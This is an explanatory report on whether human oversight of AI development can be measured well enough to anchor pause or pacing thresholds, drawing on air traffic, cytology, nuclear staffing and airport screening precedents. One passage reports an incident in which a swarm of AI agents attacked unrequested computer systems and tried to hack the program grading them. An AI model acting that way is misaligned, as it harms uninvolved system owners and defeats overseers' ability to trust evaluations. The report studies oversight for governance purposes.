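# Can human oversight capacity be measured well enough to anchor a governance threshold?

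## What it means for oversight to keep pace

Human oversight of AI development is the work people do to understand, check and correct what goes into building an AI system. For most of the field's history, the people who built the systems wrote the code and ran the experiments themselves, so people rarely asked who was checking the work. AI systems now write most of the new code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. In 2026, executives, employees and outside researchers began asking whether the people in charge can keep up, and some of them want rules that would slow or stop development if oversight falls behind. Such rules would need a measure of human oversight, and it is far from obvious that anyone can measure it well enough.

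### More code than people can review

In early June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark with figures from the company's own operations. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Such numbers make Anthropic's product look good, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. But AI writes much of the code at other companies too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Google's parent company that puts AI's share of new code there at 50%.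 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies.

Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, which Anthropic also considers somewhat high. But volume is close to the right measure of the work facing someone who has to read the code. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, work that the engineer overseeing it thought would have taken a human four years. If one engineer had read them all that month, they would have read nearly forty fixes per working day.

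The report first predicts that human review will become the bottleneck once people only review and cannot review as fast as Claude writes. It later says that code review is already "a new bottleneck" inside the company. Favaro and Clark explain this by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

An organisation can relieve a review bottleneck by slowing the work down, adding reviewers, automating the review or reviewing less. Anthropic has automated part of its review by having Claude read proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. It is much harder to tell from outside whether people are also reviewing less. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over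 from Claude less and less often, and takes this as evidence that the code works. That may well be right, but the same decline would appear if staff had stopped looking closely. One employee quoted in the report described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### How keeping pace became a policy demand

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, partly to have the option of more time to strengthen oversight.

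Two months later, the head of one of those companies took up the phrase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities might, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet.

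Amodei's essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that third parties confirm it. Amodei does not ask anyone to halt training. He argues that an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails, whereas the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a delay.

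Whether oversight keeps pace then depends on what counts as adequate, and the measures that followed in November 2026 define this by set periods of time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves AI. Anthropic would start by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter commentary on the essay, adds that safety and security work may use the model from the first day and that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*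 (Eadicicco, 2026).

A major advantage of a waiting period is that anyone with access to the company's records can check it, but it guarantees only that time passes. Fourteen days may be plenty for a small update that a full team examines, and far too few for a large one that nobody has time to look at. Enforcing a rule aimed directly at oversight would require finding out which of the two had happened.

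### Capacity, demand and the gap

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues defined an actor's oversight of AI research as the extent to which it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. This definition requires both understanding and control, so a manager who approves every change without following any of them lacks the understanding it requires.

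They then separate quantities that everyday talk of "keeping up" runs together. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to oversee: the expertise to understand the work, plus the labour and tools to check and correct it. *Oversight achieved* is how much informed checking and correction actually takes place. It can fall well short of capacity, since a company may skip checks out of negligence or to save money. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs, given its volume, its error rate and its stakes. The *oversight gap* is what remains when one subtracts the oversight achieved from the demand:

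oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Automation affects every term, in ways that both help and hurt oversight. It frees researchers from routine tasks, and AI agents leave extensive logs and can be monitored continuously to a degree that no human employee would accept. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes. But AI can produce results that people struggle to follow, such as ones that rest on novel mathematics, and it produces more work per hour. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close familiarity with the code that lets a person notice when something is wrong. If each new model is a larger jump than the last, each decision to build one also has higher stakes.

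An example with invented numbers shows how capacity can rise while the gap widens. Ten engineers write most of their own code, and each could spend 10 hours a week on review. Their code needs 110 hours of checking a week, and together they do 90. When coding agents take over the writing, each engineer could review for 25 hours a week, and together they do 200, but the agents produce eight times as much code.

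| Hours per week | Before agents | With agents | With agents, if each line needs a quarter of the checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight capacity | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Oversight achieved | 90 | 200 | 200 |
| Oversight demand | 110 | 880 | 220 |
| Oversight gap | 20 | 680 | 20 |

Capacity has gone up two and a half times and the engineers do more than twice as much checking, but the gap is 34 times as wide. It would return to its original size only if the agents' code needed just a quarter as much checking per line. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the engineers spend most of the freed time on review. Chan and colleagues note that the engineers might instead use it to make the models more capable, which would speed up progress and could raise demand further.

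Hours are a crude unit, since an hour of review by someone who does not understand the code achieves very little. Demand is a deeper difficulty, because how much checking a piece of work needs depends on how much risk people will accept and what they will pay to reduce it, and people differ on both. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by looking only at whether demand rises or falls, not at its absolute level. That is reasonable for the fourteen metrics they propose, which are meant to track trends. But a rule to pause when the gap exceeds X requires somebody to decide how much oversight would make the gap zero.

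### What a threshold consists of

A governance threshold is a value fixed in advance that triggers a stated response, such as a pause or an added safeguard, when it is crossed. A regulator or company writing one has to choose a quantity, set the value, name who measures it and specify the response. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic similarly says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

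Most existing proposals base the threshold on the AI system. In Alaga and Schuett's earlier scheme, *Coordinated pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a failed test triggers a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing by when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. Other thresholds use computing power. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

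A threshold on oversight might require a company to stop merging AI-written training code if reviewers catch fewer than a set share of the faults that an outside evaluator has hidden in it, until the share recovers. This rule has the same form as a threshold on computing power or capability, but the quantity it measures behaves quite differently. A developer can calculate the computing power for a training run before it starts. Capability is harder to measure, but a stored model doesn't change, so evaluators can put the same questions to the same copy a month later. Oversight depends on people, tools and work, and it can drop in a week because two senior engineers resign or the volume of code doubles, even if no model changes.

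That instability is also what makes a limit tied to oversight attractive. A limit on computing power treats careful and careless companies alike. A limit tied to oversight would let a company with enough skilled reviewers continue, and would restrict one whose model does more work than its staff can check, even if the model is ordinary. But the rule would have to account for both the amount of work to be checked and the capacity to check it. A minimum number of reviewers, for example, is a threshold on capacity alone, and the engineers in the table would pass it comfortably.

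It also becomes harder to choose who should do the measuring. Checking a company's oversight means observing or testing its staff at work, which an outsider can do only from inside the company. Amodei's embedded evaluators, who might come from a group such as the nonprofit METR, would have that access, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without such backing, Karpf expects evaluators who sit beside far better-paid Anthropic staff either to apply for jobs there or to be outmatched, and considers the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron a closer parallel. This is a prediction based on incentives, not a finding about any evaluator's work. The concern applies more to measuring oversight than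 to counting computing operations, because the evaluator would have more to judge and the company would have more ways to influence the judgement.

### Measuring people at work

Much of the relevant experience comes from studies of people who supervise other automatic systems, such as pilots and plant operators. *Mental workload* is the demand a task places on a person relative to the attention and effort that person has available. It is high for a reviewer with forty changes waiting and an hour left. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An engineer who sees that a training run has slowed, knows why and expects it to fail overnight has all three parts. Researchers can score both workload and awareness, and a governance threshold could in principle be based on those scores.

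Whether a measure of oversight capacity should anchor a governance threshold depends on its reliability and validity. A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. It is *valid* if it tracks what it is meant to measure and predicts what matters. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, anyone who recounts last month's review comments will get the same total, but that total may be no guide to how well the reviewers understood the code if they commented on the formatting and missed the bugs.

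Proposals for addressing this fall into three groups. The first would limit overseers' workload, on the grounds that people with too much to watch cannot check any of it properly. The second would test overseers by hiding known faults in the work and questioning the people responsible for it, then use the results to decide whether development may continue. The third would base the threshold on something other than human oversight, on the grounds that no measure of it is sound enough to trigger a pause.

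## The case for limits on supervisory workload

For decades, regulators have limited how much one person may supervise. In the United States, a laboratory worker who screens cervical smears may examine no more than 100 slides a day, a nuclear plant must keep a minimum number of licensed operators on shift, and air traffic managers receive a warning when too many aircraft are heading for one controller's airspace. Regulators set these thresholds without first working out how to measure attention or understanding. They found something they could count, chose a number that experienced people considered reasonable, and in some cases changed it when it proved wrong.

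This is the best argument for a similar limit on AI development, such as a cap on agents per engineer or on code changes per reviewer per day. A company that wanted more output from its AI systems would then have to add reviewers or find a quicker way to check the work.

### Aircraft per controller

Air traffic controllers manage sectors, which are blocks of airspace with fixed boundaries. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar explain in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)* that controllers usually reach the limit of their ability to keep aircraft safely apart before a busy sector runs out of physical room. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, therefore gives each sector a Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), the number of aircraft above which its traffic software raises a red alert.

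For more than two decades the FAA calculated the MAP from a single fact about the sector, the average time a flight spends in it. The calculation allowed 36 seconds of a controller's time per aircraft, which corresponds to 25 aircraft in 15 minutes. Vern Payne of the FAA, whose answers appear in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of questions put to experts at an international workshop, traced the figure to observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. Since 36 seconds is 0.6 of a minute, the formula was:

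MAP = average minutes in the sector ÷ 0.6

The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) bases a sector's MAP on how long flights take to cross it, from 5 aircraft for a three-minute crossing to 18 for a crossing of 11 minutes or more. A sector that flights cross in six minutes gets a MAP of 10. Staff could adjust the result by three in either direction, or by more if the traffic managers and the controllers' own area agreed.

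The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* sets out how facilities respond to alerts. Each facility's traffic managers look at least an hour ahead. When they see a red alert, they must analyse it, tell the affected area what to expect, recommend an action and keep a log of all this for 45 days. According to Hanson and colleagues, the usual remedies are to accept the extra load briefly, split the sector in two or assign another controller. If those don't suffice, managers can space the aircraft further apart, reroute them or hold them on the ground. If a sector raises alerts day after day, the facility has to study why and may redraw the sector. A problem the facility cannot solve goes to a regional office, which must produce a draft action plan within 60 days.

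The MAP therefore has the main parts of a governance threshold, but trained staff decide how to respond and may let the traffic through. The FAA also enforces the limit on itself. The AI equivalent would be closer to a company's internal alarm than to a regulator's order to stop.

The stopwatch formula was crude, and its users knew it. Hanson and colleagues examined 779,095 flights through 42 sectors around Miami during five months of 2015, and compared the formula's MAP values with those the Miami centre had published. In one sector, where flight times varied widely, the formula gave 18 but the centre had set 10. In another, where flight times were short and uniform, the formula gave 10.6 but the centre had set 15. Hanson and colleagues infer that the Miami staff had corrected for complexity from experience, although they had no record of the staff's reasons. The calculated value also depended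 on which week of traffic was used. Over seven consecutive autumn weeks, it varied by 1.9 aircraft in the average sector and by 4.6 in the worst.

In 2018 the FAA announced a replacement for its 1995 method of calculating alert values for air traffic sectors. *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (FAA, 2018) explains that the old method ignored the complexity of each sector's traffic, did not adjust as sectors changed, and did not cover the combinations of sectors that controllers often work as one. The new method, described in the FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, adds up the estimated time for each task a controller performs, such as accepting an aircraft from a neighbouring sector, clearing it to climb or scanning the screen. It sets the workload limit at 90% of the available time, or 810 seconds in every 15 minutes. Analysts then sort the sector's traffic by complexity,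 find an alert value for each type and average these values, weighted by how often each type occurs. Local experts can still adjust the result. In one worked example, the values range from 17 to 22 aircraft and the weighted average is 20.

Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes a simulator used by Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. The simulator runs a day of traffic through a sector and records the time each task takes. The sector reaches its theoretical capacity when a controller is busy for 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. The remaining 18 minutes are for general monitoring of the radar screen and for recovery, which the simulator cannot record as separate events. Eurocontrol arrived at 70% by tuning the simulator against real-time simulations with controllers, and at least two working controllers from every unit under study help check the model.

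Eurocontrol's network managers restrict flights to keep traffic within the hourly capacity that each country's air traffic service declares for its sectors, so the 70% figure doesn't bind anyone directly. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) lists simulated and declared capacities for sectors in the upper airspace around Maastricht. The simulated capacity was higher than the declared one in one sector (42 flights an hour against 33) and lower in another (45 against 50).

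Brazil and Saudi Arabia assume that a controller has at most 60% of the time available for planning how to separate aircraft. Asked at the same workshop why the FAA uses 90%, Payne replied that American controllers have more automation, which relieves them of other duties and leaves more time for keeping aircraft apart, according to ICAO. That probably explains part of the difference, but the percentages also measure different things. The FAA counts scanning the screen as a task within its 90%, whereas Eurocontrol leaves general monitoring in the unrecorded 30%. A workload ceiling is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the tasks that count towards it.

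### Replacing the count with a complexity score

Ten aircraft cruising in parallel are much easier for a controller to handle than ten that are climbing, descending and crossing, so researchers tried to build a better measure than the aircraft count. *Dynamic Density* (Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues, 1998) added eight terms to the count. Three covered changes of heading, speed and altitude, two covered aircraft that were close together, and three covered predicted conflicts at different distances. To test the measure, observers sat behind controllers at four Denver sectors for 24.5 hours and logged actions such as radio calls. With all terms weighted equally, the eight added terms explained an average of 22% of the variance in controller activity that the count had not explained.

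In a later, larger study, *Dynamic Density*, Kopardekar and Magyarits replayed 72 half-hour traffic samples from four control centres to 72 controllers and supervisors, who rated the complexity every two minutes and produced more than 6,400 ratings. The aircraft count correlated with the ratings at 0.48, and a score combining all the variables from four rival formulas correlated at 0.62. The aircraft count therefore accounted for about 23% of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation) and the combined score for about 39%, a real improvement that still left most of the variation unexplained.

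The score was also awkward to use. Prevot and Lee point out in *Trajectory-Based Complexity (TBX)* that the weights varied greatly between sectors and held only for those on which researchers had fitted them. Some terms were too uncertain to predict an hour or two ahead, as managers need to do. Managers also could not easily tell how to respond to a high score, whereas they know to move some aircraft elsewhere when there are too many.

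Prevot and Lee's alternative keeps the aircraft count but adjusts it for conditions, like a "feels like" temperature. In their example, 18 aircraft in a sector with a storm may feel to the controller like 22 in normal weather. The FAA's current method is similar in that complexity affects where analysts set the MAP, but the alert still depends on a number of aircraft. After two decades of research into complexity, the people running the system still wanted a unit they could count and act on. Anyone designing a workload limit for AI should probably expect operators to want the same, and account for complexity when choosing the value of the limit.

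### Slides per screener

The limit in cervical cytology is much stricter. A cytotechnologist examines each smear, or Pap test, under a microscope for abnormal cells. Most smears are normal, so the job is to find the few abnormal ones among many. A missed abnormality may be discovered only years later, when it has become cancer.

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on women who had come to harm after laboratories missed such abnormalities. Screeners at some of the laboratories were examining about 200 slides a day or more, according to Birdsong (2012), a pathologist who later reviewed the history for a federal advisory committee. Congress passed a law in 1988, and the limit of 100 slides took effect in 1993. Birdsong told the committee that there was "no robust data" behind the number, but that a limit was clearly necessary. *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez's (2016) presentation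 for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes the number to expert consensus.

The US federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, closes several loopholes. A screener must take at least eight hours to examine the maximum of 100 slides, an average of 4.8 minutes each, and may examine only 50 in four hours. The limit covers a person's work at all laboratories, so a screener cannot examine 100 slides at one and 50 more at another. The maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

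Each screener also has a personal limit, which may be lower than the national maximum of 100 slides. The laboratory's technical supervisor sets it according to how well the screener catches abnormalities, as measured by a second look at 10% of the cases the screener called negative and a comparison of the screener's readings of abnormal slides with the supervisor's own. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months.

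Laboratories must record how many slides each person examines and for how many hours. Inspectors check these records and cite laboratories that keep them badly or fail to lower the limit for shorter workdays. A laboratory that does not correct its deficiencies can face fines or lose its certificate. States can set stricter rules. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed standards that would limit a screener to 80 gynaecological slides in 24 hours.

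In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which automatically scans a slide and directs the screener to 22 small areas, or fields of view. If the screener sees nothing wrong in them, the slide passes as negative. Otherwise the screener examines the whole slide. A second system, FocalPoint, followed in 2008 and shows 10 fields (Gagnon, 2012). The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first system and 170 with the second, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Gutierrez notes that the manufacturers' trials behind those limits recorded how many slides people screened in a day, but not how long they spent on each one.

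Laboratories soon counted in different ways. Some slides got only a glance at selected fields, others a glance followed by a full review, and it was unclear how much of the daily limit each should use up. In 2010 the FDA settled the matter with a system of weights:

| Type of review | Counts as | Implied time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fields of view only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Full manual review only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
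| Fields of view, then full review | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A screener's daily total may not exceed 100. If one machine-screened slide in five needs a full review, the average slide counts as 0.7, and a screener can handle about 142 a day. The limit now depends on how much work the machine leaves for the person, and a limit on AI-written code would need the same kind of adjustment. The FDA took seven years from the first approval to make this change.

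*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System Leads to Significant Reductions in Screening Accuracy* (Elsheikh et al., 2010) found that screeners missed more abnormalities when they went beyond 100 machine-screened slides a day, half the number the device's label had allowed. The study followed only a handful of screeners, but a task force convened by the American Society of Cytopathology recommended, based on the wider evidence, that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per screener.

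The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also timed 102 cytotechnologists at work. Gutierrez reports that the median time for a full manual review fitted the limit of 100 slides quite well, but that a calculation based on the slower quarter of reviews could require a change in the limit. The FDA presentation also proposed personal weights, which software would update from each screener's speed over the previous two to four weeks. This would make the limit more precise, but speed is a poor basis for it unless somebody also checks accuracy, because a screener who became careless would look fast and be given a higher limit.

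### Operators per reactor

Nuclear regulators instead set a minimum number of people. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's longstanding staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), a site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

The Commission adopted these numbers after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, largely on professional judgement about the large plants of the day. Staffing is a condition of the plant's licence, and the Commission stations inspectors at the plants. If an operator is unexpectedly absent, a plant's technical specifications typically allow it to run one person short for up to two hours while it finds a replacement. A plant that broke the rule would face enforcement action, which can include fines.

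A minimum headcount works as a workload limit only if the work per plant stays roughly the same. Small modular reactors did not fit that assumption. NuScale designed a plant in which operators in one control room would run up to 12 small reactors, but the Commission's staffing table had no entry for more than two reactors per control room. Extending the table in proportion would have required many operators for reactors that need very little from them.

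The Commission already had a procedure for such cases. In its 2005 guidance, NUREG-1791, it asks an applicant who wants to depart from the staffing table to analyse every task the crew must perform, then show with real crews in a simulator that the proposed number of people can perform them. The scenarios must include hard cases, such as faults in several reactors at once. Evaluators check whether the crew takes the necessary actions in time and collect questionnaire scores of workload. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators for 12 reactors. After further trials it proposed three, and the Commission approved that plan in 2021.

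This may be the most useful of the three precedents for AI governance. The default number applies to everyone, and a company that wants to use fewer people must show in advance that a smaller crew can cope, so the regulator doesn't need to know the right number for every new design. The weakness is that no NuScale plant was running when the Commission gave its approval, so the soundness of that approval depended on whether the simulator included the emergencies that operators would eventually face.

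### Agents per supervisor

The precedents set limits for aircraft, slides and reactors, and an AI company would want to know how many agents one person can supervise. Robotics researchers call this number *fan-out*. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) estimates it from neglect time (NT), which is how long an agent can work before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long each check takes.

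Suppose a supervisor checks an agent and sets it going again. The agent then works alone for NT minutes. During that time the supervisor can check NT/IT other agents before having to return to the first. Adding the first agent gives the total:

N = NT/IT + 1

If agents work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 4, the supervisor can check five others while one works, so N, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 6.

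The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the supervisor moves from one agent to the next without delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time an agent spends waiting, WT. An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another, because the supervisor needs time to get back into the problem, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. The formula becomes:

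N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A wait of 4 minutes doubles the effective length of each check to 8 minutes. N falls to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, so the limit, rounded down, is 3 agents.

In Cummings and Mitchell's tests of people supervising simulated drones, including the time drones spent waiting for a supervisor cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because supervisors lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and people had to step in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

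Faster agents, like waiting, reduce the number of agents one supervisor can handle. An agent that works twice as fast reaches its next checkpoint in half the time, so NT drops from 20 minutes to 10. If the check still takes 4 minutes and there is no wait, N is 10/4 + 1 = 3.5, so the supervisor can again handle only 3 agents. The supervisor can make at most fifteen four-minute checks an hour, however fast the agents work. Faster agents therefore don't increase the amount of checked work unless each check covers more of it.

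The formula also leaves out the quality of each check. If the supervisor cuts each check from 4 minutes to 1, N rises from 6 to 21, even if the one-minute checks find nothing. Someone has to decide separately how long an adequate check takes. The cytology rule, for example, allows 4.8 minutes per slide.

### How busy is too busy

*Utilisation* is the share of available time that a person spends on tasks that need attention. It is 100% at the maximum fan-out. In the first example, each agent needs 4 minutes of attention in every 24-minute cycle, so six agents fill all 24 minutes. That leaves no time for breaks, surprises or thought, so any practical limit has to be lower than the maximum fan-out.

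In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) looked for the point at which performance breaks down. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness fell. Cummings and Guerlain proposed 70% utilisation as the level above which a significant decline becomes likely, and suggested that it might apply to other kinds of supervision.

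A 70% ceiling further reduces the number of agents in the earlier examples. The table treats the wait as time the supervisor spends getting back into the problem.

| Situation | NT | IT | WT | Agents at 100% utilisation | Agents at 70% or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 20 min | 4 min | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| With a wait | 20 min | 4 min | 4 min | 3 | 2 |
| Agents twice as fast | 10 min | 4 min | 0 | 3 | 2 |

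The match with Eurocontrol's 70% is not enough to establish a fixed limit on human attention. The missile experiment tested only three levels of load, so it shows only that performance broke down somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles. Eurocontrol's figure depends on which tasks its simulator records, and the FAA sets its limit at 90%. Still, all three figures leave some of the hour free, and a regulator could reasonably start at 70% and adjust from there.

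### What made these limits workable

Each precedent has a unit that two people would count the same way. An inspector can count slides and operators from a laboratory's or a plant's records, and radar shows how many aircraft are in a sector. When machines began to pre-screen slides, the unit became ambiguous, and laboratories disagreed about the count until the FDA redefined it. AI agents are easy enough to count, but one agent can start others, and a code change can be one line or ten thousand.

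The tasks were also stable. Conventional Pap smears changed little between 1993 and 2003, so a workload limit that worked at the start of that decade still made sense at the end. The FAA kept its 36-second assumption for over twenty years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staffing table lasted until someone designed a very different plant. Whether such limits suit AI work depends heavily on this kind of stability, because the time an agent can work unattended may change with every new model.

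Finally, regulators had years of incidents to learn from. When a patient is found to have cervical cancer or a serious precancerous change, the eCFR rule requires the laboratory to re-examine any negative slides it still holds from that patient's previous five years. Each re-examination shows whether a screener missed something, and the laboratory's records show how many slides that person examined that day. Over time, these cases can provide evidence for a limit first chosen by consensus. A company could also use expert judgement to set its first limit on agents per engineer. To improve that limit, it would have to trace faults back to the reviews that missed them and know how much each reviewer was handling at the time.

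## The case for testing whether overseers catch errors and understand the work

Limiting workload gives reviewers more time, but they can still miss errors. At the European airport described in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), security screeners usually moved from the X-ray monitor to another post after about 20 minutes. When testers carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, the screeners missed about a fifth of them. Short stints probably help, since CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes of busy screening. But a record of hours worked would not have shown how many items the screeners missed.

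People who favour testing would therefore base a governance threshold on what overseers can demonstrate. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether a company meets the human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act. An inspector could use a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has been trained and has a stop button. Or the inspector could watch overseers at work and record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is much cheaper, but a company could tick every item while its overseers caught nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers mostly judge AI agents by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter, so ordinary product data would not expose the problem either.

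### False threats in real luggage

In a *seeded-error test*, someone hides known faults in the work and measures the share that reviewers catch. Many airports run such a test all day using threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag.

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each of two image libraries held about 1,000 threat images, at least 600 of them showing homemade bombs. The software added a randomly chosen image, in a random position, to 2.9% of bags. Airports generally use a rate between 1% and 4%. Screeners knew the software was testing them, but not when. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the machine immediately revealed whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without the added image. If not, staff inspected the bag further.

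The score is the hit rate, the share of fictional threats the screener catches. The test also gives screeners practice. Real bombs are extremely rare at checkpoints, and people are worse at spotting things that hardly ever appear.

In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a set value must take additional training, and some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the score. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar rule at American airports. Federal managers checked the scores every month and sent anyone below a target percentage, which the government kept secret, for remedial training. Screeners who failed a covert test, in which someone carries a real threat item through the checkpoint, had to stop doing that task at once and retrain before returning to it. Regulators have already attached automatic consequences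 to a measure of what people catch, although these apply to one screener at a time and do not close the airport.

Whether the scores deserve that role depends on their reliability and validity. Buser and colleagues examined about 1.2 million responses to fictional threats by 728 screeners over four years. To measure reliability, they split each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the two hit rates agreed across all screeners. A reliability of 1 means that the differences between screeners' scores are entirely real, and 0 means that they are pure chance. More images make the score more reliable. If a score has reliability *r*, a score based on *k* times as many images has reliability:

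r(k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 125 images on average. Specialists in testing accept that level for a first impression or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for an individual. By the formula, reaching 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images. Buser and colleagues put the average at 481, but the average screener saw only 345 in half a year.

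The scores also became less reliable as screeners scored higher. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last, by which time the average hit rate was above 90%. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are due more to chance. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This keeps the test informative but makes a fixed threshold harder to interpret, because a hit rate can fall just because the images have become harder.

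The evidence on validity is encouraging. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates on fictional threats with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests. A screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher than another's had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real ones, so a screener with a 90% hit rate will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. TIP is good for ranking screeners and for showing whether a group is getting worse, but anyone setting a rule that stops work below a given hit rate would need to know what share of real faults overseers with that rate catch.

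The hit rate also ignores false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%, as would a code reviewer who rejected every change. The test also has to be running to produce a hit rate. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, blamed such gaps partly on new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the TIP software, which staff had therefore left switched off. According to GAO, the TSA also concluded that pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable.

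An AI company could run a similar test on its code reviewers. An evaluator might alter a proposed code change so that it counts a failed experiment as a success, record whether the reviewer objects, and remove the fault before anyone merges the change. This last step requires more care than it does at an airport, where the gun is fictional, because the planted bug is really in the code until someone removes it.

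### A minimum level of understanding

A reviewer who catches planted faults may still not know what to do when a fault arises that nobody thought to plant. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that overseers therefore need a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They define it as the least understanding a person needs, in a given field, role and way of using AI, to check outputs for more than surface plausibility, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another.

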